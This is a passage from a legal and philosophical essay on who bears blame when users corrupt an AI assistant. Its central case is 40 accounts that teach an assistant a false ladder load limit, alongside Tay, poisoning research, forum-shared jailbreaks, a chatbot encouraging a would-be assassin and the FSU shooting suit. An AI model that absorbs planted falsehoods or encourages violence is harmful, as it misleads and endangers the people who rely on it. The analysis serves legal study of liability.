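Much of the appeal of the deployer's defence comes from treating blame as a fixed total, so that the more the users bear, the less is left for the company. Zimmerman rejected this view in another 1985 paper, "Sharing Responsibility". How responsible someone is depends on facts about that person, such as what they did, what they knew and what they could control, and not on other people's guilt. If two assassins independently fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim, each is fully responsible for the death.

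Some philosophers think that when it takes both assassins' bullets to kill, each assassin is less responsible, because each shot only partly caused the death. Even if they are right, the first assassin's responsibility would be just as low if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by accident, so the second assassin's guilt isn't what lowers it.

Compensation is a fixed total. The customer lost $100,000, so every dollar the users pay is a dollar the firm does not have to pay. Perhaps that is why people move so easily from arguing about who pays to treating blame as if it also had to add up to 100 per cent.

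Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, considers cases where one person acts through another. A man called Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one version, he shoots at Mouzone himself, with an 80 per cent chance of killing him. In the other, he truthfully tells a third man, Omar, that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, knowing there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone as a result. Omar is free to do nothing, but he decides on revenge and kills Mouzone. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both versions, and that Omar is presumably fully to blame as well in the second. He uses "fully" to mean without excuse and in proportion to the harm that the person intended and foresaw.

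One objection is that people are less reliable than guns. Omar might have spotted a police car and gone home, so Stringer had less control over the result than if he had fired the gun himself. Blomberg replies that reliability matters mostly because it lets people foresee what will happen, so someone with good enough foresight can be responsible for the outcome of a very fragile chain of events. He also notes in passing that having several possible intermediaries can make the outcome more reliable. Deployers are in that position because they can predict the behavior of a million users fairly well, even though they can't predict what any one user will do.

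Most deployers, unlike Stringer, want nobody to get hurt. Blomberg thinks it plausible that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing are to blame for it, but not fully. That seems right for the tool-hire firm, which is less to blame than the 40 account holders because it was careless and they were deceitful.

This view and the deployer's both hold that the users are more to blame, but they differ on what happens once the deployer learns what the users are doing. If the deployer's blame is lower because it was merely careless, it rises as soon as the deployer finds out, but if it is lower because the users chose freely, it stays low whatever the deployer knows.

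If blame is not a fixed amount divided among the parties, users also can't reduce their own guilt by pointing out that the firm made the system easy to corrupt, just as a thief can't by pointing out that the gate was open.

### When the company knows

Suppose the tool-hire firm's staff do notice that groups of accounts have been planting false claims about the equipment. They leave the overnight learning on because customers like the assistant and hire more tools when they use it. The same customer then falls off the same ladder. The users have done exactly what they did before, so the argument from the last free wrongdoer still implies that the firm has no responsibility for the fall, which is very hard to believe.

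The usual word for the firm's new position is complicity, which means being involved in someone else's wrongdoing. Philosophers disagree about what complicity requires.

In *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz (2000) argues that people share accountability for what a group does only if they intend to take part. People act together when each intends to do their part in something collective, and anyone with that intention is accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference their own part made. Kutz describes a bank robbery in which somebody kills a guard. The driver knows that he is taking part in a robbery, but not that the target is a bank. The gun dealer should have checked his customer's police record and didn't. By Kutz's test, the driver counts as one of the robbers because he meant to help with a robbery. The dealer doesn't, because he meant only to sell a gun, though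 he may well be to blame for a separate wrong, his lax standards.

The tool-hire firm looks like the dealer even after it finds out about the false load limit, because it wants hire fees and the false limit does nothing to bring them in. So by this test the firm is not complicit in the users' scheme, though it is now to blame for its own recklessness.

In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) proposes an alternative to Kutz's account, in which people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. This might apply to an employee whose job is to increase usage at a company that ignores abuse, but the account is more about the employee's tie to the company than the company's tie to its users.

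Lepora and Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), require much less for complicity than Kutz does. On their account, people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrongdoing and either know that they are contributing or are at fault for not knowing. They need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. *What is complicity?*, a table of cases based on the book, excludes anyone who did not know that they were contributing or that the act was wrong, so the shopkeeper with the crowbar is not complicit. The firm that found out is plainly complicit. A firm that took care not to find out is also complicit, because its ignorance is its own fault.

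How much blame this brings depends on four things, according to Lepora and Goodin: how bad the main wrongdoing is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes this as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

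The formula's structure is informative even though nobody could fill in real numbers. A bank teller who hands over the cash at gunpoint has no responsibility for doing so, so both halves of the formula are zero. He is complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense but not to blame. For a helper who shares none of the wrongdoer's purpose, only the second half is zero, and the first can still be large.

In the tool-hire firm's case, the wrongdoing could cripple someone, and the firm's contribution is considerable because there would be no false answer without the assistant. Once the firm finds out about the wrongdoing, its responsibility increases because it is no longer just careless but acting knowingly. It never shares the purpose behind the wrongdoing.

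The formula does not include profit, but profit can matter indirectly, because a company that keeps a feature running for the money can hardly claim that it had no choice. Profit can also give the company and the abusers a shared purpose. If customers pay for a feature precisely because they can abuse it, the company's income depends on the abuse, and it would not want the abuse to stop. Such a company is starting to look like a participant by Kutz's test as well. The tool-hire firm does not yet share its customers' purpose, since it would be happy for the false claims to stop.

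The obvious objection to Lepora and Goodin's account is that it makes everybody complicit. A phone company, for example, is complicit in fraud because it knows that fraudsters use its lines. Lepora and Goodin can accept this, because their formula measures only what counts against an act, and other considerations may outweigh it. A phone network does enormous good and could not screen out the fraudsters without listening to everyone's calls. The tool-hire firm, by contrast, would lose almost nothing by stopping its assistant from learning load limits. For a deployer that knows about the abuse and carries on, this account seems better than Kutz's, under which the deployer is complicit only if it means to join in.

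### Forty accounts

Kutz's account handles the users better. Only 20 accounts had to repeat the claim to the assistant, and 40 did. If any one account holder had stayed out, the customer would still have fallen. Each holder can therefore truthfully say that their own chats made no difference.

This is a version of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Kutz regards it as typical of modern life. He writes that the most important harms are produced collectively and that individuals rarely make a difference to whether they occur. If people are responsible only for the effects they produce, accountability disappears. Combined with the deployer's defence, this leads to an absurd result. The firm blames the users, each user points out that her own contribution changed nothing, and nobody is held responsible for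 a dangerous lie that 40 people agreed to tell.

This problem arises when a system learns from the combined input of many people, but not every attack works that way. When a user told Tay to repeat a slur and it did, that user's request produced the tweet. In the experiments on ratings and planted documents, a couple of hundred bad items were sometimes enough for the attack to work, and one determined person could supply that many.

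The standard thought experiment is Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers", from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), retold in the New Statesman. In the ordinary case, a torturer causes agony by turning a victim's dial from one to 1,000. In the variation, a thousand torturers share a thousand victims, and each torturer turns every victim's dial up by one notch. No victim can feel a single notch, but by the end they are all in agony. The torturers all seem to have done something terrible, even though none of them made anyone noticeably worse off.

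Parfit argued in the book that we go wrong if we look only at the effects of each act, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do harm. Petersson observes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation* that Parfit based this mainly on cases where the acts overdetermine the harm, meaning that there were more of them than the harm required, as in the ladder case. Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together.

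Without that appeal, one could say that a holder did not know in advance that her lie would be superfluous. If each of the other 39 is as likely as not to go through with the plan, the chance that exactly 19 of them do, so that her account is the one that meets the assistant's threshold, is about one in eight. That is a serious risk to take with a stranger's spine. But if each of the others is 90 per cent likely to go through with it, the chance drops to about one in ten billion. On this approach, each attacker has less to answer for when the attack is better organised, so the approach can't fully explain their responsibility.

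Kutz's answer avoids this problem. Each holder agreed to the plan and did her part, so she is accountable for what they did together, even if the others could have been relied on to do it without her. Lepora and Goodin reach a similar result by different reasoning. They treat people who act in unison as full partners in the wrong, not merely as complicit in it. Each is responsible for all of it, as business partners can each be liable for all the firm's debts.

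A superfluous account can also count as a contributor, because Hart and Honoré allow a cause to be a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions. Any account holder and any 19 of the others are just enough to teach the assistant the false limit, and without her the 19 fall short. In that sense, all 40 contributed if they all spoke up before the same nightly update.

Someone who joined in only after the assistant had adopted the claim did not contribute even in that sense. She is still accountable by Kutz's test, because she meant to take part. That seems right, though many people would probably blame her a little less.

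Each of the 40 holders is to blame for joining a plan that put anyone who asked about the ladder in danger. The blame for a fall can't be divided equally among them, because then they could have halved their guilt by recruiting 40 more people. Most of them may have pictured a silly answer on a screen rather than a customer on the ground, in which case they were reckless and not murderous, but each was reckless about the whole fall. Whoever organised the plan is more to blame, having also talked the others into it.

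Tay's attackers were less organized. Some of them coordinated, by Microsoft's account. Others presumably saw the attack and joined in, and a few may have acted alone, unaware of the others. Kutz's test works well for the coordinated group. Its application to people who joined in casually is less clear, and it doesn't apply to those who acted alone, who are to blame only for what they themselves got Tay to say or helped to teach it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, takes Kutz's principle as an attractive starting point but argues that it needs expanding.

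An attacker can also spread a small harm very widely. Somebody who poisons a popular assistant so that it recommends a slightly worse product may cost a million people a few cents each. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) asks what victims may do to defend themselves against people who inflict small harms on a great many others. According to the chapter's abstract, he tentatively concludes that in some cases such a person may even be liable to be killed. That conclusion need not apply to product recommendations, but if small harms can add up to such serious liability, an attacker can't excuse the attack by saying that no single victim lost much.

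The number of people who lied also makes the tool-hire firm harder to excuse. The assistant would have learned the false limit even if 20 of the 40 holders had dropped out, but the firm could have prevented the fall by itself. This doesn't make the firm worse than the people who lied, but it counts against the claim that they alone were responsible for the harm.

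## When someone else's deliberate act breaks legal causation

If the injured customer sues the tool-hire firm for the $100,000, the firm can turn its moral defence into a legal one by arguing that, even if it was careless, it did not legally cause the fall, because 40 other people chose to lie. The but-for test doesn't settle this, since the customer would not have been hurt if either the firm's learning rule or the lies had been absent. Courts therefore also ask whether the harm is closely enough connected to the defendant's carelessness for the defendant to pay for it, which is the question of proximate cause.

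An intervening act is another person's act that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Many intervening acts leave the defendant liable. One that relieves the defendant of liability is called a superseding cause, but the definition includes no test for which acts qualify, and judges have used at least two.

### From six factors to one question

Many American judges take their tests from the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 442 of the second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, lists six things to consider:

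1. whether the intervening act brought about a different kind of harm from the one that the defendant's carelessness would otherwise have caused;
2. whether the act or its consequences look extraordinary in hindsight;
3. whether the act arose independently of the situation that the defendant created;
4. whether the third person did something or merely failed to do something;
5. whether the third person wronged the victim and so is liable too;
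6. how blameworthy the third person was.

The factors in the list have no set weights and can support different conclusions. Two later sections are more definite. Under section 448, an intentional wrong or crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant should have realised that somebody might take that opportunity. Under section 449, if the likelihood of a certain act is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless, that act does not protect the defendant from liability, even if it is a crime. The guard who leaves the warehouse gate open is liable under section 449, because thieves are the reason for having a guard.

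Earlier courts were much more lenient toward defendants. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) describes a 1910 Kentucky case in which a railway carelessly spilled petrol into a street, where it caught fire and injured a bystander. The court held that the railway would be liable if a man lighting his cigar had started the fire by accident, but not if he had started it on purpose. The railway's liability for the same spill and injury therefore depended on the man's intention. This is close to Hart and Honoré's view that a voluntary act breaks the chain of causation.

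The third Restatement, whose sections on physical harm were finalized in 2010, replaces the list with a single question. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. Section 34 limits a defendant's liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". A court therefore no longer weighs the third person's wickedness as a separate factor. It identifies what the defendant did carelessly and which dangers made it careless, then checks whether the victim's injury came from one of those dangers.

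The drafters, whom Kowert quotes, reasoned that it would be "anomalous and inconsistent" to call people careless for not guarding against misconduct and then excuse them because the misconduct happened. Judge Richard Posner similarly argued that a zoo that lets a tiger escape can't avoid liability by calling the tiger a superseding cause.

According to Kowert, most courts now treat intervening acts as an ordinary question of foreseeability. Some still give extra weight to crimes and treat borderline cases as unforeseeable. In 2002, for example, Massachusetts's highest court refused to hold the state liable for a parole board's decision after a paroled murderer shot a police officer.

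The newer test moves much of the argument to an earlier stage, where the court decides whether the defendant was careless at all. Kowert uses Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

A foreseeable wrong doesn't oblige anyone to prevent it at any cost. A highway authority that knows some motorists will drive drunk does not have to rebuild every bend, though it may still have to maintain the hard shoulder, which is cheaper. Suppose that planted load limits had one chance in 100 of causing a fall costing $100,000 in a given year. The expected loss would be $1,000 a year, and stopping the assistant from learning load limits would presumably cost the firm less.

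### A radio contest and a box of capsules

The classic case of liability for other people's recklessness is the Supreme Court of California's *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc* (1975). In July 1970 KHJ, a Los Angeles radio station with 48 per cent of the area's teenage audience, sent a disc jockey around the city in a red car and broadcast where he was heading. The first listener to find him and meet a condition won a small cash prize. Two teenagers in separate cars, who had reached one stop too late, raced each other to the next at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another driver off the road and killed him.

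The jury awarded the dead man's family $300,000 against the station and one of the teenagers; the other had already settled. KHJ appealed, arguing that it could assume other people would drive carefully. The judges unanimously disagreed. A defendant cannot assume this when bad driving is to be expected, and the contest was careless because of the risk that listeners would drive recklessly, which the broadcasts had encouraged. The disc jockey had noticed cars following him before. KHJ pointed out that nobody had been injured on those occasions, but the court replied that this argument would deny compensation to the first victim of any new danger.

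KHJ also relied on the rule that people have no duty to control others unless they have a special relationship with them. The court said that the rule is about failing to help (nonfeasance), and that KHJ had itself created the danger (misfeasance). A deployer sued over what its users did will usually want to describe itself as a bystander who failed to step in. That description doesn't fit the tool-hire firm, because it built a system that turns some customers' claims into advice for other customers, and that advice injured somebody.

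But *Weirum* is only partly comparable, because the listeners were reckless rather than malicious and were doing roughly what the station had urged. The court distinguished the station from a shop whose customers hurry to a sale, because the shop isn't staging a race. The tool-hire firm never encouraged anyone to lie. Microsoft did invite the public to shape what Tay said, but it didn't reward people for making Tay offensive.

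Diane Elsroth died in February 1986 after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that an unknown person had poisoned. The tampering took place after the capsules left the manufacturer, and the parties agreed that it had happened away from the shop that sold them. The risk of such a crime was known, because similar murders in Chicago in 1982 had led the US Food and Drug Administration to require tamper-resistant packaging. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal judge in New York nevertheless dismissed her estate's claims against both the shop and the manufacturer without a trial.

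The judge held that the shop had no duty to prevent this sort of tampering, and did not base the decision on superseding cause as such. The shop had no duty because the only precaution anyone had suggested was to keep the medicine behind the counter, and the same reasoning would have applied to cereal, meat and loose vegetables. The manufacturer had used three separate seals, the regulator had concluded that no packaging could be tamper-proof, and the estate offered no evidence of a feasible safer design.

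He also held, more broadly, that drug makers have no duty to design their products to frustrate criminals. He compared them to telephone companies, which don't compensate the victims of telephone fraud. This holding goes further than the facts required and fits badly with section 449. The narrower reasoning is more persuasive, and it depends on what the manufacturer had done. The judge said he could have understood the complaint about the packaging if the defendants had merely glued the carton shut.

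*Weirum* and *Elsroth* are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. KHJ could have run a contest without a chase and sold just as much advertising. The maker of Tylenol had already taken serious precautions, and nobody could name another that would have worked. The tool-hire firm has taken only minimal precautions, since it lets any 20 accounts rewrite a load limit.

How strongly something tempts people to interfere with it can also matter. In *Richards v. Stanley*, the Supreme Court of California held that, without special circumstances, a car's owner has no duty to remove the key to protect others from a thief's careless driving. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the court declined to apply that decision to a bulldozer that joyriders had started. It observed that cars "do not arouse curiosity", so theft is ordinarily the only real risk of leaving one unattended. A public chatbot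 that repeats what it learns arouses a lot of curiosity, largely because people enjoy seeing what it will say.

### Two taps and a fatal dose

British courts have reached opposite results in two cases where a stranger turned on a tap. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), an appeal from Australia to the Privy Council, somebody had blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the water running. The water ruined a tenant's stock below. The tenant sued the building's occupier under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, which makes people strictly liable if something dangerous they bring onto their land escapes. The claim failed, partly because an ordinary water supply is not the kind of special hazard the rule covers. The Privy Council also held that the occupier had not caused the flood if a stranger's malicious act was the real cause and the occupier was not at fault. Lawyers call this the "act of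 a stranger" defence.

The second tap belonged to a company in Wales. According to Estates Gazette's *Empress Car Co (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*, the company kept diesel in a yard that drained directly into a river, in a tank whose tap had no lock. A low wall around the tank was meant to contain spills, but according to InforMEA, an online collection of environmental law, the company had bypassed it by running a pipe from the tank to a drum outside the wall. In March 1995 an unknown person opened the tap, and all the diesel in the tank ran into the yard and then the river.

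The company was convicted of causing pollution, and argued on appeal that the stranger had caused it. The House of Lords dismissed the appeal in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). Lord Hoffmann, who gave the reasons, thought it a mistake to look for the cause of something without asking why one wants to know. A British case-law site's summary of the case quotes him as saying that the answer "will depend upon the rule by which the responsibility is being attributed". One of his examples was a man who leaves a radio in his car overnight and has it stolen. A criminal court will say that the thief caused the loss, but the man's wife, irritated because this is the third such theft in a year, may say that her husband did.

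The pollution statute required no proof of carelessness, and Lord Hoffmann thought it covered people who fail to guard against what others might do. He therefore didn't ask whether the company should have foreseen this particular intruder. LCCSA's case note, *Environment Agency (formerly National Rivers Authority) v Empress Car Co (Abertillery) Ltd* (1998), highlights his distinction between ordinary and extraordinary acts. Vandalism is an ordinary fact of life, so it doesn't break the chain of causation, but a terrorist attack on the tank might.

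If a statute made it an offence to cause a public chatbot to give dangerous advice, the tool-hire firm would probably be guilty on this reasoning, because online trolling is at least as familiar as vandalism. The firm had also, in a sense, bypassed its own barrier by letting the assistant's learned answer override the correct load limit in the firm's records. The stranger defence from *Rickards* wouldn't help much, because it is for defendants who were not at fault.

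In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords said that *Empress Car* was about a particular pollution statute and refused to treat it as a general rule of criminal causation. Kennedy had prepared a dose of an illegal drug for another man, who took it himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction, holding that someone who supplies a drug to a fully informed and responsible adult is never guilty of manslaughter if that adult freely takes it and dies. They reasoned, drawing on Hart and Honoré among others, that the criminal law treats informed adults as responsible for what they choose to do.

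In *Kennedy*, the person who made the free choice was also the person who died. The customer in the ladder case chose to climb based on a false figure, so the choice was not informed and the firm can't rely on it. The firm might have a stronger defence against a user who jailbreaks its assistant, understands that the resulting advice is dangerous and gets hurt by following it. However, *Kennedy* was a homicide case, and a civil court can reduce damages instead of refusing them.

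### The ladder under both tests

The older list of factors partly favors the tool-hire firm. The account holders actively lied, they wronged the customer, and their deceit was worse than the firm's carelessness. But the harm was what one would expect from a wrong load limit, and the lies were hardly independent of the firm's arrangements, since they worked only because of its learning rule. A judge could reasonably decide either way whether it is extraordinary for 40 people to conspire to lie about a ladder.

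If the lies count as an intentional wrong against the customer, section 448 makes them a superseding cause unless the firm should have realised that somebody might take the opportunity. In early 2016 the firm might have persuaded a court that it had no reason to expect this. Tay, a good deal of published research on poisoning, and Microsoft's discovery that ordinary businesses were trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories have since weakened that argument. If the holders were only reckless, expecting nothing worse than a silly answer, the firm's position is weaker still, because section 447, which covers careless third parties, is less favourable to defendants.

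The newer test reaches the same result faster. The firm was careless because its assistant could learn false safety information from customers and pass it on to someone who would rely on it. The customer was hurt that way, so the fall is within the risk that made the firm careless, and the lies are not a superseding cause. The firm is still liable, though the holders' guilt may affect what share of the damages it ultimately bears.

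This seems almost too easy, and the reason is the way the last paragraph described the risk. The same risk could be put in at least three ways:

- Somebody will misuse the assistant and somebody will get hurt.
- Customers will teach the assistant a false safety figure and another customer will rely on it.
- Forty account holders will agree to double the load limit of one particular ladder.

Under the first description, the fall was foreseeable, but so is almost any harm from almost any product. Under the third, nobody could have foreseen it, so the firm is not liable. The firm's lawyer will argue for the third description and the customer's lawyer for something closer to the first. The third Restatement acknowledges in a comment that it can't give a rule for choosing the level of detail, which leaves much to judges and juries.

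Courts have often described the foreseeable risk in fairly general terms. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Co*, a California case, a drunk driver hit a telephone booth with a man inside it. The court asked whether there was a foreseeable risk that "a car might crash into the phone booth" and injure him, not whether the company should have expected that driver on that evening. Kowert cites a New York case, *Derdiarian v. Felix*, in which a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication lost consciousness and crashed into a construction site that the contractor had allegedly failed to secure properly. The court held that a defendant does not have to foresee exactly how an accident will happen, and left foreseeability to the jury.

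Kowert infers that developers will gain little by arguing that they couldn't predict how their software would react to misuse, because courts will ask only whether misuse by third parties was foreseeable. This takes *Derdiarian* too far. In both cases the court still described a kind of accident, a vehicle running into a place where people were. "Misuse of AI" doesn't describe a kind of accident, so a developer could be liable for anything if a victim had to show only that misuse was foreseeable.

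A better way to choose the description is to ask which precaution the defendant should have taken and what that precaution was for. The tool-hire firm should have kept the assistant from learning load limits, or had someone check them, so that customers would not act on false ones. That leads to the middle description. This test also gives sensible results when the facts change. If the assistant applied the false limit to a similar ladder that the account holders had never mentioned, and a customer fell off it, the fall would still be within the risk, though nobody planned it. Suppose instead that a stranger, furious at reading the false answer online, assaults one of the firm's employees. The firm's carelessness contributed to the assault, but the assault falls outside the risk because checking load limits is not meant to protect staff from violence.

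The test can't help a victim if the defendant wasn't careless. If the firm had blocked users from changing load limits and tested the block properly, but an attacker found an entirely new way around it, a court wouldn't need to discuss superseding causes. The firm would win, as the maker of Tylenol did, because it hadn't been careless.

### Proposals for AI developers

Scherer's 2016 article on AI regulation, which Kowert quotes, raised the possibility that a court might treat a learning system's experiences after release as a superseding cause. That would be very generous to developers, since they designed the system to learn after release. Kowert gives the example of a robot butler that picks up its owner's racism and attacks a delivery driver. The owner corrupted the robot, but its main selling point is that it learns from its owner.

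Kowert rejects both total liability for developers and none at all. He predicts that superseding cause will rarely release a developer completely and that juries will instead use the user's misconduct to reduce the developer's share of the fault. Developers could still argue that they were not careless, because the only way to prevent misuse would be to stop the software from learning, which would make it nearly useless. Kowert expects this argument to fail because, after an accident, an expert witness can nearly always name some small change that would have prevented it, and a few more lines of code seem like little extra work to a jury.

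The worry about hindsight is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on the case. A tool-hire firm already knows its own load limits and does not have to learn them from customers, which was obvious before any accident. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent list for most topics, so the developer's argument is much stronger there.

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for developers and policymakers, also treats third-party misuse as part of ordinary negligence law, covering intervening agency after duty, breach and proximate cause. It considers both models that people use to inflict large-scale harm and models that inflict it themselves, and it discusses how developers might reduce their exposure to liability. Precautions against misuse could hardly reduce that exposure if a user's wrongdoing always ended the developer's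 liability.

Two papers from 2026 give safeguards a larger role. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use the way an AI system operates as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the system as a legal person. Courts would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. They would then map how developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users each contributed to the harm. Under this approach, weak safeguards would count against a developer, and a user who had to work hard to defeat strong ones would presumably appear most responsible.

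In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which covers criminal law and AI agents that hire people to carry out tasks, Krook (2026) proposes offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. The jailbreak itself would then be evidence of a guilty mind, which would help prosecutors, who otherwise have to infer what a user wanted from an ambiguous conversation. Krook also proposes strict liability offences for developers, covering public harm and systemic risks, so a user and a developer could both be guilty.

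English criminal courts can already convict people who encourage a crime without committing it themselves. Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen and received encouraging replies before he was arrested in the grounds of Windsor Castle. A human friend who gave the same replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and the law does not regard software as having intentions. The judge did not focus on the liability of the company that ran the chatbot, and such a company would normally lack the intention too.

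One could combine these ideas into a rule that excuses developers only when users have defeated strong safeguards. Such a rule is appealing because it rewards precautions and puts most of the burden on people who knew they were breaking in. It also fits the more persuasive part of *Elsroth*, where the packaging could stop everyone except what a company official called "the Rembrandt kind of criminals".

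A jailbreak may take real skill to find, but once it is posted on a forum, others can simply paste it. The strength of a safeguard therefore has to be measured at the time of the harm, not at release. A developer that knows about a widely shared jailbreak and doesn't make a reasonable effort to respond should no longer be excused by the user's deliberate act.

The rule wouldn't help the tool-hire firm in any case, because the 40 account holders didn't bypass a safeguard. They told the assistant something false, and it learned the claim in the way its designers intended.

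### The Florida State University case

American courts may soon say more about deliberate crimes and chatbots. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. The student accused of the attack has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the accused plan the attack. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

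The reported allegations concern answers that ChatGPT gave when asked, not a jailbreak or a system that users had taught to misbehave, so in this report's terms the case may involve misuse without corruption. It still raises the main legal question, because someone else's deliberate crime came between the chatbot's answers and the deaths.

According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the suit argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan to harm the public. CyberScoop reports a further allegation that ChatGPT could recall the accused's earlier conversations. The family says that hundreds of chats, taken together, showed a threat that OpenAI should have recognised. If that is true, the memory feature somewhat strengthens the case, because it is harder for OpenAI to argue that each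 question looked innocent on its own when the system could connect them.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman said ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal. According to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*, he also called the chatbot a general-purpose tool and said the company shared information with the police after it identified an account it believed was linked to the accused.

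In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it had no means of knowing about the gunman's plan and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October Joshi responded that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment's protection of free speech to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). That month OpenAI also moved to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). No ruling on these motions appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

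Much of this dispute is about how generally to describe the risk. Joshi's statement describes it broadly, as something that had happened before and was bound to happen again, while OpenAI describes it narrowly, as one man's plan on one day. The approach suggested for the ladder depends instead on the purpose of the missing precaution. An alert for users who seem to be planning violence is meant to prevent violence, so if OpenAI was careless not to have one, a shooting would be within that risk. Whether it was careless is much harder to decide, and depends on what was in the chats, how many innocent people ask similar things, and how often an alert would send the police to the wrong person.

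OpenAI's point about a duty to warn could end the case before a court reaches any of this. If Joshi claims only that OpenAI failed to step in, she will probably need to show a special relationship that required it to act. If she claims that ChatGPT's answers made the attack easier or deadlier, she can argue, as the family in *Weirum* did, that the company helped create the danger. The *Weirum* court also refused to let the First Amendment excuse physical injury merely because words had caused it. But *Weirum* is a California decision that doesn't bind a court applying Florida law, and a radio station urging teenagers to race is quite different from a chatbot answering questions.

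The claim that the information was freely available raises a separate problem for Joshi under the but-for test. If the gunman would have found the same facts with a search engine and done the same thing, ChatGPT's answers made no difference, and it wouldn't matter whether his crime was a superseding cause. Her lawyers would have to show that the conversations gave him something a search would not have, such as advice fitted to his plan.

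## Defective products, foreseeable misuse and defeated safeguards

The customer who fell off the ladder may struggle to prove what the tool-hire firm's staff knew or failed to test. Product liability offers another way to sue, because it depends more on what a company supplied than on how the company behaved.

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its blueprint. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A product has a design defect if the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker fails to warn people of a risk that isn't obvious. Makers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, but for design and warning defects most courts now ask whether the maker's choice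 was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test.

Everyone who uses a hosted assistant gets much the same software, so there is usually no manufacturing defect, where one unit is faulty and the rest are sound. Most product liability claims about corrupted systems will therefore concern design or warnings.

### Two tests for a bad design

Under the older test, from section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the newer test, a court weighs the risks of the design against its benefits. The third Restatement's 1998 volume on products has a more demanding version, which requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk and kept the benefits. According to Sharkey, few courts require this, though most weigh risk against usefulness to some extent.

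The consumer test favours the customer here. People who ask a hire firm's assistant about one of its ladders expect the firm's own figure, not one that 20 strangers could change. People's expectations of a general-purpose chatbot are much less clear. After ten years of news stories about Tay and its successors, many probably expect one to say false or vile things if somebody pushes it. The test therefore gets easier for deployers to pass as bad chatbots become more familiar, which seems backwards.

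Weighing risks against benefits gives a steadier answer, provided the court compares the right designs. Suppose that learning from chats saves the firm $20,000 a year in staff time, and that planted load limits create an expected loss of $1,000 a year, as in the earlier calculation. The customer's alternative is an assistant that still learns from chats but has its load limits locked to the firm's records. That would keep nearly all of the $20,000 and remove nearly all of the $1,000. The firm's design therefore fails by a wide margin, even though its lawyer can argue that the assistant saves far more than it loses.

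A learning system that is easy to corrupt is defective when somebody could have prevented the injury by making it harder to corrupt, without making it much less useful. Ease of corruption alone is not a defect. A chatbot that accepts a user's invented dragon for the length of a story is easily led, and the user wants it to be.

The middle condition will be the hardest for claimants to meet. Someone injured after an attack through user ratings might argue that the developer should have mixed in more honest ratings, but Hillel and colleagues found that this helped little. A limit on how far any group of accounts can shift the model seems more promising, though the claimant would need an expert to show that it works.

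### Whether advice is a product

All of this depends on the law treating the assistant as a product. American courts have traditionally limited product liability to tangible things and left services to negligence. Sharkey describes the awkward results, including *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to pick and eat. A federal appeals court dismissed their product claims against the publisher because the book's contents were "pure thought and expression". It distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, since people use a chart's technical data directly.

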